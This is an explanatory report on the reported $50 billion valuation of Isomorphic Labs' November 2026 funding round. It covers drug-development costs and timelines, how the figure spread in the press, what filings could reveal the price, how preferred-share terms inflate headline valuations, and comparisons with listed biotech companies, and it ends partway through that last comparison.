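# The reported $50 billion valuation of Isomorphic Labs in its November 2026 Series C

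## Isomorphic Labs and how a new drug is developed and paid for

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design medicines. It is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, although outside investors have held shares since 2025. On 17 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $5 billion. The company has not disclosed its valuation, which press reports put at about $50 billion. It has no drug on the market and none in human trials. In its announcement, it reported "positive preclinical results" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), meaning results from the laboratory and animal tests done before a drug is given to people. Investors therefore paid mostly for future drugs, and the usual course of drug development gives some idea of how far off those drugs are.

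### The company

Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units it is made of. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic Labs and Google DeepMind released in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including the small molecules that make up many drugs.

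Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does, so a good prediction of how a molecule fits a protein helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making. But Isomorphic Labs' *Solve all disease* notes that "a structure prediction is not a medicine", because a medicine must also avoid affecting similar molecules in the body and safely change the course of a disease. The company built the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a set of AI models for designing drug molecules, to address these further problems. The company's name comes from its founder Demis Hassabis's conjecture that biology and information science may share an underlying structure, so that one could map onto the other.

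Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, has been chief executive of Isomorphic from the start. In the founding statement, Isomorphic Labs (2021), he wrote that he would hold the post for an "initial phase" while remaining chief executive of DeepMind. Instead, he kept the Isomorphic post and gave up the DeepMind one. On 5 August 2026 he handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Older articles, such as Lichtenberg (2026), *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*, from January, call him chief executive of Google DeepMind. In messages to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Hassabis would continue to lead Isomorphic, and Hassabis wrote that he would be "leaning into" that role.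 Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the same change for Fortune. Isomorphic thus gets more of its founder's time, though he still holds two other posts.

Max Jaderberg, the president, oversees day-to-day operations. He took over from Colin Murdoch on 1 January 2026. He was one of the company's founding staff and had been its chief AI officer, and before joining he led a research team at DeepMind. When Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced his appointment, it had grown to more than 300 employees in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

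### Two routes to income

Isomorphic can earn money by designing molecules for established drugmakers, and it can develop drugs of its own. It is trying both.

The company signed its first partnerships in January 2024, with the American drugmaker Eli Lilly and the Swiss drugmaker Novartis. Lilly agreed to an upfront payment of $45 million, which is due on signing whatever happens later (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). Lilly may also pay up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, which it owes only if a programme reaches an agreed stage or sales level. (A programme is a project to find and develop a drug against one biological target.) If a drug reaches the market, Lilly would also owe royalties, which are a percentage of the drug's sales and in this case rise in steps to the "low double digits".

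Novartis signed on similar terms for three undisclosed targets. According to Isomorphic Labs (2024), Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestones, plus royalties starting in the mid-single digits. It also agreed to cover some of the research costs. In each contract, the guaranteed money is about 3 per cent of the maximum before royalties, and the rest depends on molecules that did not exist when the companies signed.

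Isomorphic has no partner to share the costs of its own drugs, which so far are in oncology and immunology. It must pay for the laboratory work, the animal tests and eventually the human trials, unless it licenses or sells a drug along the way. In return, it keeps the profit from a successful drug instead of receiving a royalty of perhaps a tenth of sales. It can therefore earn far more per drug than it would with a partner, but it also bears the full cost of every failure.

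### From target to patient

A new drug begins with a target, usually a protein whose activity drives a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, alter it many times to make it stronger, more selective and less toxic, and choose one version as the candidate to develop further. In written evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, Isomorphic Labs said this work takes the industry six years on average and that AI can cut it to months, but the company did not cite a programme of its own that had gone that fast.

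The next step is preclinical testing, in which scientists use cell cultures and animals to learn whether the candidate is toxic and whether it has the intended effect. If the results are good enough, the developer applies to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, for permission to test the drug in people.

Human trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 tests mainly safety and dosage, in 20 to 80 people according to *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery*. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit in 100 to 300 people. Developers often split phase 2 into two parts. Phase 2a looks for the first evidence of an effect in patients and phase 2b is used to choose the dose, according to *Trained Immunity*, a guide to drug development in one branch of immunology. After phase 2, a developer can ask the FDA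 how to design its phase 3 trials, which are by far the most expensive. Phase 3 tests for benefit in large groups, generally against treatments doctors already use. The developer then submits all its data for review and can start selling the drug only after approval.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed recent breakdown of the time and money spent on developing a drug. Its estimates are based on thousands of negotiated contracts for clinical trials between 2000 and 2018, whereas most earlier studies relied on totals that drugmakers reported. The table combines the paper's averages with the points at which a partner would typically pay. Isomorphic has not published the exact events that trigger its milestone payments.

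| Stage | Time until the next stage begins | Average cash cost (2018 dollars) | What a partner may pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | About 6 years (Isomorphic's figure) | No separate estimate | Upfront payment on signing; some research costs |
| Preclinical tests | 31 months | $11.8 million | Milestones |
| Phase 1 | 17 months | $7.1 million | Milestones |
| Phase 2 | 27 months | $21.0 million | Milestones |
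| Phase 3 | 26 months | $89.3 million | Milestones |
| FDA review | 16 months | $2.6 million | Milestone on approval |
| Sales | – | About $41 million for further studies | Royalties; milestones for sales levels |

The path from the first preclinical tests to approval thus takes 117 months on average, or just under ten years, about seven of them after the first dose in a human. The same data give about eleven years for cancer drugs and about nine for drugs that act on the immune system, the two fields where Isomorphic has its own programmes. Adding six years of discovery brings the overall average to nearly sixteen years, slightly above the 10 to 15 that *Trained Immunity* gives as typical.

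Newer estimates of the time spent on human trials are longer. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, put the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive for Applied Clinical Trials, gives medians of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the 2025 increase erased the previous year's improvement. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 a year before. The idle time between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

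The estimates differ partly because Sertkaya and colleagues measure from the start of one phase to the start of the next, as phases often overlap. Adding up their full phase lengths and the regulatory review gives 9.7 years, close to IQVIA's figure. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which reviews earlier studies, gives 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval for 2011 to 2020. Ten years seems the safer assumption for a drug that has yet to enter trials, and at that pace one that began phase 1 in 2027 would finish in about 2037. The same paper reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which regulators can grant on early evidence, tend to complete clinical development about three years sooner.

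### What an approved drug costs

Published estimates of the cost of a new drug range from under $200 million to well over $2 billion, largely because they count different things. Sertkaya and colleagues show this with a single set of data. They estimate that a developer spends an average of $172.7 million in cash on a drug that succeeds, including studies after approval. But most candidates fail, and developers have to recover the cost of those failures from the drugs that succeed. To include failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering that stage will reach the market. They estimate that chance at about one in eight for drugs entering phase 1, so the $7.1 million cost of phase 1 becomes about $57 million per approved drug. Applying this adjustment to every stage raises the total to $515.8 million.

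The last step is to add the return that money tied up in a drug could have earned elsewhere, assumed to be 11 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as about three dollars. With this return included, the average cost is $879.3 million, or $1.2 billion for cancer drugs.

Other estimates are higher. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) studied 268 drug developers and found an average cost of $1.31 billion for drugs approved in 2019, after the same two adjustments. The median was $708 million, so a few very expensive drugs pull the average up. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* gives the newest estimate, $2.67 billion for 2025. It covers 20 of the largest drugmakers and compares their total research spending, including failures,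 with the number of drugs in their late-stage pipelines. The estimate rose by a fifth from 2024, partly because the number of late-stage drugs fell by 4.6 per cent. It is probably a better guide to what big companies spend than to what one more drug would cost a small company.

How far $5 billion would go for Isomorphic depends heavily on which estimate is used. Excluding the cost of capital, which is not a cash expense, it would cover the development of nearly ten approved drugs at Sertkaya and colleagues' average, but fewer than two at Deloitte's.

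The breakdown by stage also suggests where better drug design could save money. Preclinical work accounts for only 6.8 per cent of the cash spent on a successful drug. Its share rises to 27 per cent when failures are included, because developers also pay for this work on candidates that later drop out, and to 40 per cent when the cost of waiting is added, because they pay for it first. Faster and more accurate early work is therefore worth more than its small cash cost implies. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, has suggested that AI could eventually take five years off discovery but, as Lichtenberg reports, that no algorithm can bypass safety trials in people. If she is right on both points, even a company with an excellent drug-design system would wait most of a decade between finishing a molecule and making the first sale.

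### Funding rounds and valuations

The $82.5 million that Lilly and Novartis paid upfront would not pay for developing one average drug through to approval, even if nothing failed. A company in this position needs outside money long before it has sales, and usually raises it by selling shares.

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. Companies label their rounds with letters. Isomorphic's Series A, its first round with outside investors, raised $600 million in March 2025, and its Series C took place in November 2026. The valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares in the company, including those not sold in the round.

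Suppose a company with 8 million shares raises $20 million by selling 2 million new ones at $10 each. Its pre-money valuation, before the new investment, is $80 million, and its post-money valuation, which includes the investment, is $100 million. The new investors own a fifth of the company. Only $20 million has changed hands. The other $80 million is the value of the existing shares at the new price.

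Pre-money and post-money valuations differ by the amount raised, which is $5 billion for Isomorphic's Series C. If a report gives a single figure without saying which valuation it is, both valuations are uncertain by $5 billion.

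## What was reported about the valuation and what the company disclosed

The figure of about $50 billion comes from Bloomberg, which attributed it to unnamed people on 4 November 2026, 13 days before Isomorphic announced the round. Isomorphic later confirmed the amount raised and named its main investors, but it has not disclosed a valuation for this round or the two before it. As of early December 2026, no document giving the round's price has become public.

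### Bloomberg's two reports

Bloomberg first wrote about the round on 8 October. 董 summarised its report in *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that discussions were at an early stage, that the valuation would be at least $40 billion and could reach $50 billion, and that the details might change. Isomorphic did not respond to a request for comment. Deutscher (2026) wrote the same day, in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* on the technology site SiliconANGLE, that Bloomberg did not specify how much the company wanted to raise or who was likely to invest.

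By 4 November, Bloomberg's sources were describing a more definite deal, in which Isomorphic would raise about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. They said the financing had not closed and, again, that the details could change. The technology site The Next Web relayed the report a day later in Dina (2026), *Isomorphic Labs in talks to raise $5bn at a $50bn valuation*, noting that it had not independently verified the information. The article does not indicate whether the $50 billion is pre-money or post-money.

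Bloomberg's unnamed sources have a good record on Isomorphic's fundraising. On 8 May 2026, they said the company was in advanced talks to raise more than $2 billion in a round led by the New York venture firm Thrive Capital, with Alphabet taking part (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding*, 2026). Four days later, Isomorphic announced a $2.1 billion round led by Thrive, with Alphabet among the investors. The sources were also right about the $5 billion in November.

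However, Isomorphic later published all of these details. It has never published a valuation, so nobody outside the deals can check whether the same people are equally reliable on price. Someone who knew the size of the round probably also knew roughly what the shares would cost, so the true figure is probably somewhere near $50 billion. But the price was not yet final when Bloomberg's sources described it, and shares in listed AI companies were falling at the time. People who discuss a deal with reporters may also want the reported figure to be high, because a high valuation makes existing shareholders look successful and can attract other investors.

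### How the figure spread

Many later articles repeat the $50 billion figure, which can make it look better established than it is. Their differences come from how each writer handled Bloomberg's reporting. Two October headlines based on the same Bloomberg story gave figures $10 billion apart. Deutscher's headline has "up to $50B", while the news site Semafor used the bottom of the range for Gonzalez (2026), *Alphabet's biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation*.

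After the announcement on 17 November, some writers dropped the qualifications. *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026), published the next day on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), put the valuation at $50 billion, citing Bloomberg. Two days later, a second Huxiu article, *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (2026), gave the valuation as already above $50 billion, without citing a source. The writer may have added the new $5 billion to the reported figure, or may have worded the claim loosely. Within 16 days, the reported valuation had gone from "about $50 billion" for a deal under discussion to "more than $50 billion" for a completed one, with no new source.

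Other writers were more careful to separate the reported valuation from what the company disclosed. In *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生*, 王 (2026) wrote on 19 November that media had earlier put the valuation at about $50 billion, but that the company had not disclosed one for this round. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn from Sequoia and Greenoaks for AI drug design* (Dina, 2026), published by The Next Web on the day of the announcement, made the same distinction and traced the figure to Bloomberg's report from earlier in the month.

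The evidence comes from one news organisation, which reported twice on the same negotiation, possibly using the same sources. A second outlet with its own sources would strengthen the evidence considerably, but none of the later articles cites any such sources. They also give no valuation for the deal as it closed. The $50 billion describes terms under discussion about two weeks earlier.

### What Isomorphic announced

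Isomorphic Labs confirmed in its news release that it had raised $5 billion. Two American venture capital firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the round. Andreessen Horowitz, another American venture firm, joined as a new investor, along with several others that Isomorphic did not name. Alphabet made what Isomorphic called a "continued significant investment", and every existing outside investor also took part. According to the second Huxiu article, this was the largest single funding round in biotechnology history. The previous record was the $3 billion that Altos Labs, a company working on ageing, raised in 2022.

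The release does not include a valuation, share price or percentage stake. Reuters reported that Isomorphic declined to disclose the valuation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). If so, the omission was deliberate, but private companies often don't disclose their valuations, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether the reported number is too high or too low.

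Isomorphic called the round "oversubscribed", which means investors offered more money than the company accepted. This gives some indirect support to the reported figure, since a company with more offers than it needs has little reason to accept a price much lower than the one it has been discussing. But Isomorphic did not say how large the excess was, and companies use the word freely because outsiders cannot check it.

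It is also unclear how much of the money came from outside Alphabet. The named investors include Alphabet and two of its own investment funds, GV and CapitalG. For the previous round, 董 reports that Alphabet supplied a large part of the $2.1 billion and that Hassabis declined to disclose either Alphabet's stake or the valuation. A parent company has other reasons to invest in its own subsidiary, so the price it is willing to pay is weaker evidence of the subsidiary's value than the price an outside investor would pay. However, Greenoaks and Sequoia, which led this round, were not existing investors, so they had no earlier stake to protect.

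Isomorphic plans to spend the money on developing IsoDDE further, building models for areas of biology that the engine does not yet cover, and working with partners on how diseases arise. It will also use the money to continue building up the staff and systems it needs to take drugs into human trials. In an interview with Bloomberg that Dina summarises, Hassabis said that the company had more than 20 programmes under way and would expand from small molecules into nearly every type of drug, including large biological molecules such as antibodies. He said the aim was a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year".

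The release does not break the $5 billion down between these uses, so it doesn't show how investors arrived at a price. It also includes little about the drugs. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, Isomorphic published no data behind its positive preclinical results and did not identify the first candidate it will test in people or say when it will do so. In January, Hassabis expected the first trials to begin by the end of 2026. In November he would not give Bloomberg a new date, but he said that regulatory submissions were on track and that the company would have more to announce in 2027. Investors may well have seen confidential data before they agreed to a price, as is normal for a deal of this size.

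### The earlier rounds

Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds in less than two years. The company did not disclose its valuation in the first two rounds either, so it is hard to tell how quickly the valuation was rising.

| Round | Announced | Amount raised | Lead investors | Valuation disclosed by Isomorphic | Valuation from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | None | $2.4 billion (Dealroom) |
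| Series B | 12 May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | None | $8.4 billion (Dealroom) |
| Series C | 17 November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | None | About $50 billion (Bloomberg's unnamed sources) |

Thrive, Alphabet and GV invested in the first round. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet's AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025) reported that the valuation was undisclosed. All three invested again in the second round, along with four new investors: CapitalG, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. Reuters' *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery* (2026) reported that Isomorphic completed that round "at an undisclosed valuation".

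In its statement on the May round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described the funding as "further validation" of its progress in drug design. We think this is an overstatement. The round shows that a group of investors, some of them already shareholders, found the company's case persuasive, but we can't tell how persuasive without knowing the price.

The two earlier valuations in the table come from Dealroom, a commercial database of start-ups, and look like estimates. Each is exactly four times the amount raised, as it would be if Dealroom had assumed that the new investors bought a quarter of the company. Two negotiations more than a year apart would be unlikely to produce exactly the same ratio. The assumption is reasonable when the real price is unknown, because start-ups often sell about a fifth or a quarter of their shares in a round. But it would be a poor guide to the latest round if Bloomberg's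 figure is right. Four times $5 billion is only $20 billion, whereas a post-money valuation of $50 billion would mean that the new shares made up just a tenth of the company.

This also makes it hard to say how much the valuation has risen. The table's figures give about a sixfold increase in the six months after May, but that calculation divides an unconfirmed figure by Dealroom's estimate, which is probably based on a rule of thumb. In October, 董 described the price under discussion as a large increase on the previous round, in the same article that reports Hassabis's refusal to give the earlier valuation. A large increase is plausible, but its size is unknown. If the investors in May paid well above Dealroom's estimate, the increase was smaller.

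### Documents that could reveal the price

The most direct evidence would be a filing with Companies House, the UK's public register of companies. A British company that issues new shares must file form SH01 within one month. The form must include the number of new shares, the amount paid for each, and a statement of capital with the total number of shares after the issue. Multiplying the amount paid per share by that total gives a post-money valuation.

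For example, suppose a return recorded 5 million new shares at $1,000 each, which would account for the full $5 billion. If the company then had 50 million shares in total, the post-money valuation would be $50 billion. If it had 55 million, the post-money valuation would be $55 billion, and the reported $50 billion would match the pre-money valuation. A single form could therefore show both the share price and whether the press figure was pre-money or post-money. The result might still need some adjustment, because companies often have several classes of shares with different rights, and the statement of capital leaves out shares promised to staff but not yet issued, which investors usually count when they quote a valuation.

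The summary on the register can mislead, so one has to open the form itself. The Companies House filing list for *ALTOS LABS UK LIMITED*, the Altos group's British company, shows total capital of £0.0012 in a return for October 2025 and £0.0013 in one for February 2026. These figures are the face values of the shares, which are unrelated to what investors would pay for them.

A more serious problem is that the investors may not have bought shares in the British company at all. A 2024 copy of Companies House's *ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED* (company number 13223825) lists two directors and a corporate secretary, and Hassabis is not among them. CorpSignals' *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a commercial summary of the company's filings from spring 2026, still lists two directors, both in post for about five years. Investors who lead a round of several hundred million dollars commonly get a board seat,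 yet this board apparently did not change after Thrive invested in 2025. The simplest explanation may be that outside investors hold their shares in a parent company, and that the British company is a subsidiary with a board suited to one.

CorpSignals also lists no owner for the company, and suggests that this is because no shareholder has as much as 25 per cent. That would be surprising, because Alphabet founded the business and it took its first outside money only in 2025. We think a holding company in the ownership chain is more likely, though we are not confident. The most recent share issue in the summary dates from 31 August 2025, five months after Isomorphic announced its Series A. It could be a late instalment of that round, but it could equally be a parent company passing money to its subsidiary. If so, the group would have set the share price on the form itself, and multiplying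 that price by the number of shares would not give the valuation that investors agreed to. If the parent is registered in a place with looser disclosure rules, such as Delaware, the public may never see the equivalent document.

The lack of a filing so far is normal. If the British company issued the new shares on the day of the announcement, it would have until 17 December to file a return. Its yearly confirmation statement, which can include changes in shareholders, is next due in early 2027.

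Alphabet's accounts are another possible source. The first to cover the round will be those for the last quarter of 2026, which Alphabet normally publishes in early February. They may not help much, because Alphabet reports Isomorphic together with its other young businesses. As long as it controls Isomorphic, it can also record the sale of shares to outsiders without stating what the whole company is worth. If a share sale ended Alphabet's control, American accounting rules would require it to revalue its remaining stake at current prices and report any gain. Dividing the value of that stake by the percentage Alphabet still held would give a rough valuation for the company.

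Some of the other investors may eventually publish figures. If an investor reports both what it paid and the percentage it received, readers can calculate the valuation. For example, paying $100 million for 0.2 per cent of the shares implies a valuation of $50 billion. Of the named investors, the UK Sovereign AI Fund is perhaps the most likely to publish both figures, because it spends public money and Parliament can question it. The British government set it up in April 2026 with £500 million, so any stake it holds in Isomorphic is likely to be small. American mutual funds also have to publish lists of their holdings, usually with the number of shares and their estimated value. If one of the unnamed new investors is such a fund, its reports would show an approximate price per share, but calculating the valuation would still require the total number of shares from Isomorphic or its parent.

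News about Isomorphic since the round includes a research deal with the American drugmaker Merck two days later, which Eluri (2026) discusses in *Milestone Monday*. The price of Isomorphic's shares remains undisclosed.

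## How the price of a funding round relates to a company's worth

Even if Isomorphic confirmed the $50 billion figure, it would only be the price per share that investors paid for a small block of new shares, multiplied by the company's total number of shares. The new shares probably carry rights that many of the older ones lack. If so, those older shares are worth less than the new ones, and the figure is too high.

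### What $5 billion buys

If the reported $50 billion is post-money, the investors in the round bought 10 per cent of the company. If it is pre-money, the post-money valuation is $55 billion and they bought about 9.1 per cent. The press accounts do not specify which, although Dina's wording, that the round "would put" the valuation at about $50 billion, fits a post-money figure slightly better. The difference is less than one percentage point, so the examples below use 10 per cent.

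### The right to be repaid first

US venture capital firms almost always buy preferred shares, according to *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023). In the usual version, when someone buys the company, the holder can either take back what they invested before ordinary shareholders receive anything, or convert their preferred shares into ordinary ones and take a proportional part of the sale price.

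Suppose investors pay $5 billion for 10 per cent of a company on these terms, and all the other shares are ordinary. If the company later sells for $20 billion, a tenth of the price is only $2 billion, so the investors take their $5 billion back instead. The owners of the other 90 per cent divide the remaining $15 billion. Each preferred share therefore pays out three times as much as an ordinary one.

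| Sale price | New investors receive | The same 10% in ordinary shares would receive | Left for the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | $15 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |

The repayment right makes no difference if the company sells for $50 billion or more. But nobody knows the sale price in advance, so the right works like insurance, and investors will pay more for a share that has it. Multiplying that higher price by the total number of shares values every share as if it had the right, although in this example nine out of ten do not.

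Isomorphic's terms are not public. The firms that led its round are American, so preferred shares are likely, but the repayment right could be stronger or weaker than in the example. The investors in the two earlier rounds may have similar rights. If all three groups ranked equally and the company sold for $5 billion, they would split that sum in proportion to what each had put in, $7.7 billion in total, and the newest investors would get back about $3.2 billion.

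The right also usually ends if the company lists on a stock exchange, because preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones automatically. Some investors negotiate terms that let them refuse conversion if the listing price is too low, or that require the company to give them extra shares to make up the loss.

### How large the overstatement usually is

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020), the main study of this problem, examined 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It estimated that post-money valuations were on average 48 per cent higher than what the companies were worth. An overstatement of that size would turn a reported $50 billion into about $34 billion. The study estimated that every company in the sample was overvalued, by between 5 and 187 per cent, with a median of 37 per cent.

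The researchers took the terms from the companies' charters, legal documents that American companies file with the state where they are incorporated. Lawyers and law students read the charters and recorded what each class of shares would receive in a sale or a listing. The sample includes only American companies because the researchers could not get foreign companies' contracts.

Their model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares. It simulates many possible futures for the company, with large swings in value and an average wait of four years before a sale or listing, and calculates what each class of shares would receive in each one. The estimated worth of the company is the starting value at which the newest shares are worth exactly what the investors paid.

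The payments company Square, for example, sold new shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it went public, and priority over all other shareholders if it was sold. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that Square was actually worth $2.2 billion. Square went public 13 months later at $9 a share, and a 2017 draft by Gornall and Strebulaev put its value before the money raised in the listing at $2.66 billion. Because the listing price was below $18.56, the protected investors received $93 million of extra shares.

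The terms of a round can also hide a fall in a company's value. In 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36 per cent above that of its previous round, but it promised the new investors twice their money back if the company was sold. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's worth had dropped by 67 per cent. A higher price for Isomorphic in November than in May would therefore prove that the company had become more valuable only if the terms of the two rounds were similar.

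### What this could mean for Isomorphic

One of the study's worked examples resembles Isomorphic's reported deal. In it, investors buy 10 per cent of a company with a plain right to get their money back, and the valuation is 30 per cent too high. The researchers then change one term at a time. The last column of the table applies the study's percentages to $50 billion, treated as a post-money valuation.

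| Terms for the newest investors | Overstatement in the example | Worth implied by a $50 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Money back in a sale, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% | $38.5 billion |
| Money back in a sale, ahead of everyone else | 36% | $36.8 billion |
| Money back in a sale or a listing | 56% | $32.1 billion |
| Twice their money back in a sale | 94% | $25.8 billion |

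The percentages come from a hypothetical company worth about $1 billion, and the overstatement is probably smaller for one as large as Isomorphic. Larger companies are more likely to list than to be sold, and a plain repayment right ends on listing. The 2017 draft put the overstatement at only 12 per cent for Uber, whose newest investors had few special rights. At that rate, $50 billion would correspond to about $45 billion. But the result depends heavily on the contract. If Uber's newest investors had been able to block a listing at a low price, the overstatement would have been 52 per cent.

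There is some reason to expect Isomorphic's terms to be plain. Companies tend to offer investors generous protection when they have trouble raising money, and Isomorphic reported more demand than it could accept. The 2017 draft has some evidence for this pattern from 44 companies that had since listed, been bought or closed. The average overstatement at the last funding round was 79 per cent among the fifth with the worst outcomes and 43 per cent among the fifth with the best. The sample is small, but the difference is consistent with weaker companies having to concede more.

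The overstatement also depends on how long investors wait for a sale or listing. When Gornall and Strebulaev doubled the average wait to eight years, the median overstatement fell from 37 to 29 per cent. Isomorphic's first drugs are probably about ten years from the market, but the company could list or be sold well before then.

### Later research

The original model assumed that future funding rounds would not shift value between groups of shareholders. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) dropped that assumption and applied a new model to 19,000 companies. Later investors often demand strong rights of their own, which weakens earlier investors' protections. The newest preferred shares were still worth 56 per cent more than ordinary shares on average, but future rounds greatly reduced the value of the strongest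 protections.

According to another version of the abstract, in *Call For Papers for Fall 2023, deadline 8/25* (2023), the average overstatement of the post-money valuation is 39 per cent, and ignoring future rounds more than doubles the apparent effect of repayment rights. Accounting for future rounds is probably relevant to Isomorphic, which may well need more money before it has a drug to sell.

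In the example with plain terms, 7 of the 30 percentage points of overstatement come from counting shares set aside for future staff. Halving the other 23 points would leave an overstatement of just under 19 per cent, so $50 billion would correspond very roughly to a worth of about $42 billion.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar result for companies in which American mutual funds had invested. The newest and best-protected shares were worth 48 per cent more than the older shares the funds held. Their result is only partly independent, because they used the same kind of model and the same assumption about how much company values fluctuate. They also found that it would take extreme assumptions to eliminate the difference, such as an expected wait of more than 15 years for a sale or listing, or a company worth over five times its post-money valuation.

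The funds nevertheless reported their older shares at almost the same price as the new ones, about 43 per cent above the model's estimate. *Private company valuations by mutual funds*, a paper by the same team, found that funds update such values infrequently and change them sharply when there is a new round. If a mutual fund ever publishes a value for its Isomorphic shares, that value may just be the price of the latest round.

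### Who set the price

All of these adjustments depend on the newest shares being fairly priced. If the investors in Isomorphic's round overpaid, the company is worth even less than the adjusted figures, so it matters who agreed to the price and what they stood to gain.

The best evidence for the reported $50 billion valuation is that the round's leaders, Greenoaks and Sequoia, had no earlier stake in Isomorphic. For them, a higher price only meant fewer shares for their money. Thrive, which led the round in May, had been a shareholder since 2025 and could report a gain on its earlier investment if the price rose. The November price is therefore a better guide to the company's worth than the May price, although even experienced investors can be wrong about a company with no drugs in trials. In a survey cited by Gornall and Strebulaev, 91 per cent of venture capitalists said unicorns were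 overvalued.

This argument assumes that the lead investors paid the reported price, which is no longer safe to assume for AI companies. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* describes a round by the data centre company Starcloud, which announced a valuation of $1.1 billion. According to two people familiar with the deal, the venture firm Benchmark had led a first instalment at a valuation of $250 million, days before other investors bought in at more than four times that valuation. *The Art of the Two-Step*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, compares selling shares at two prices in this way to "selling the same house twice in the same afternoon" and cites a count of 20 such deals by Carta, which manages share records.

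Nothing published suggests that Isomorphic sold shares in this round at two different prices, but doing so could put the headline valuation well above the one implied by the average price. If investors had put in half of the $5 billion at a post-money valuation of $25 billion and the other half at $50 billion, they would together own 14.5 per cent of the company. The average price would imply a valuation of about $34 billion.

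Alphabet's part in the round is weaker evidence of Isomorphic's worth, because when a parent company overpays for new shares in its own subsidiary, the excess goes into a business it already largely owns. If Alphabet had held 70 per cent of Isomorphic and overpaid by $100 million, roughly $70 million of the excess would still have belonged to it through its shares. Its actual stake is undisclosed. If Alphabet and the other existing shareholders supplied half of the money, new investors bought only about 5 per cent of the company.

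The price is also a limited guide to the whole company's worth because the round sold only about a tenth of the shares. On a stock exchange, shareholders who think a price is too high can sell, which pushes it down, but in a private round they usually just decline to take part, so the price reflects the views of more optimistic investors. The excess demand Isomorphic reported suggests it could have sold somewhat more shares at this price. A drugmaker buying the whole company might pay more per share, because it would gain control of the technology. But at the reported price, the rest of the company would cost about $45 billion, nine times what investors put into this round.

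## How $50 billion compares with other biotech and AI companies

If Isomorphic were publicly traded, a $50 billion valuation would place it among the ten or so largest listed biotech companies, and it would be the only one without a product on sale. The valuation is less unusual among AI companies, because investors have valued AI laboratories at tens of billions of dollars before they had any revenue. Whether the reported figure looks high therefore depends largely on which group is the better comparison.

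### Listed biotech companies

The share-data site Alpha Spread ranks 1,166 biotech stocks by market value at current share prices. The list is undated, but it predates December 2026 because it gives a share price of €782 for the Belgian-Dutch drugmaker argenx, which passed €1,000 on 2 December. The top nine run from AbbVie, at $506 billion, down to argenx, at $55 billion. Just above argenx are Natera ($57.5 billion), which sells genetic tests, CSL ($62.7 billion), which makes medicines from blood plasma, and Moderna ($78.6 billion), best known for its Covid-19 vaccine.

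A company worth $50 billion would rank tenth at best. Many biotech companies with substantial sales rank far lower. The accounting firm EY (2026) counted a record 72 with revenue above $500 million in 2025.

Two companies, argenx and Alnylam, have recent figures for both value and revenue. The annual revenue rates in the table are four times each company's third-quarter revenue. Each company appears twice because their values changed so much within a few weeks.

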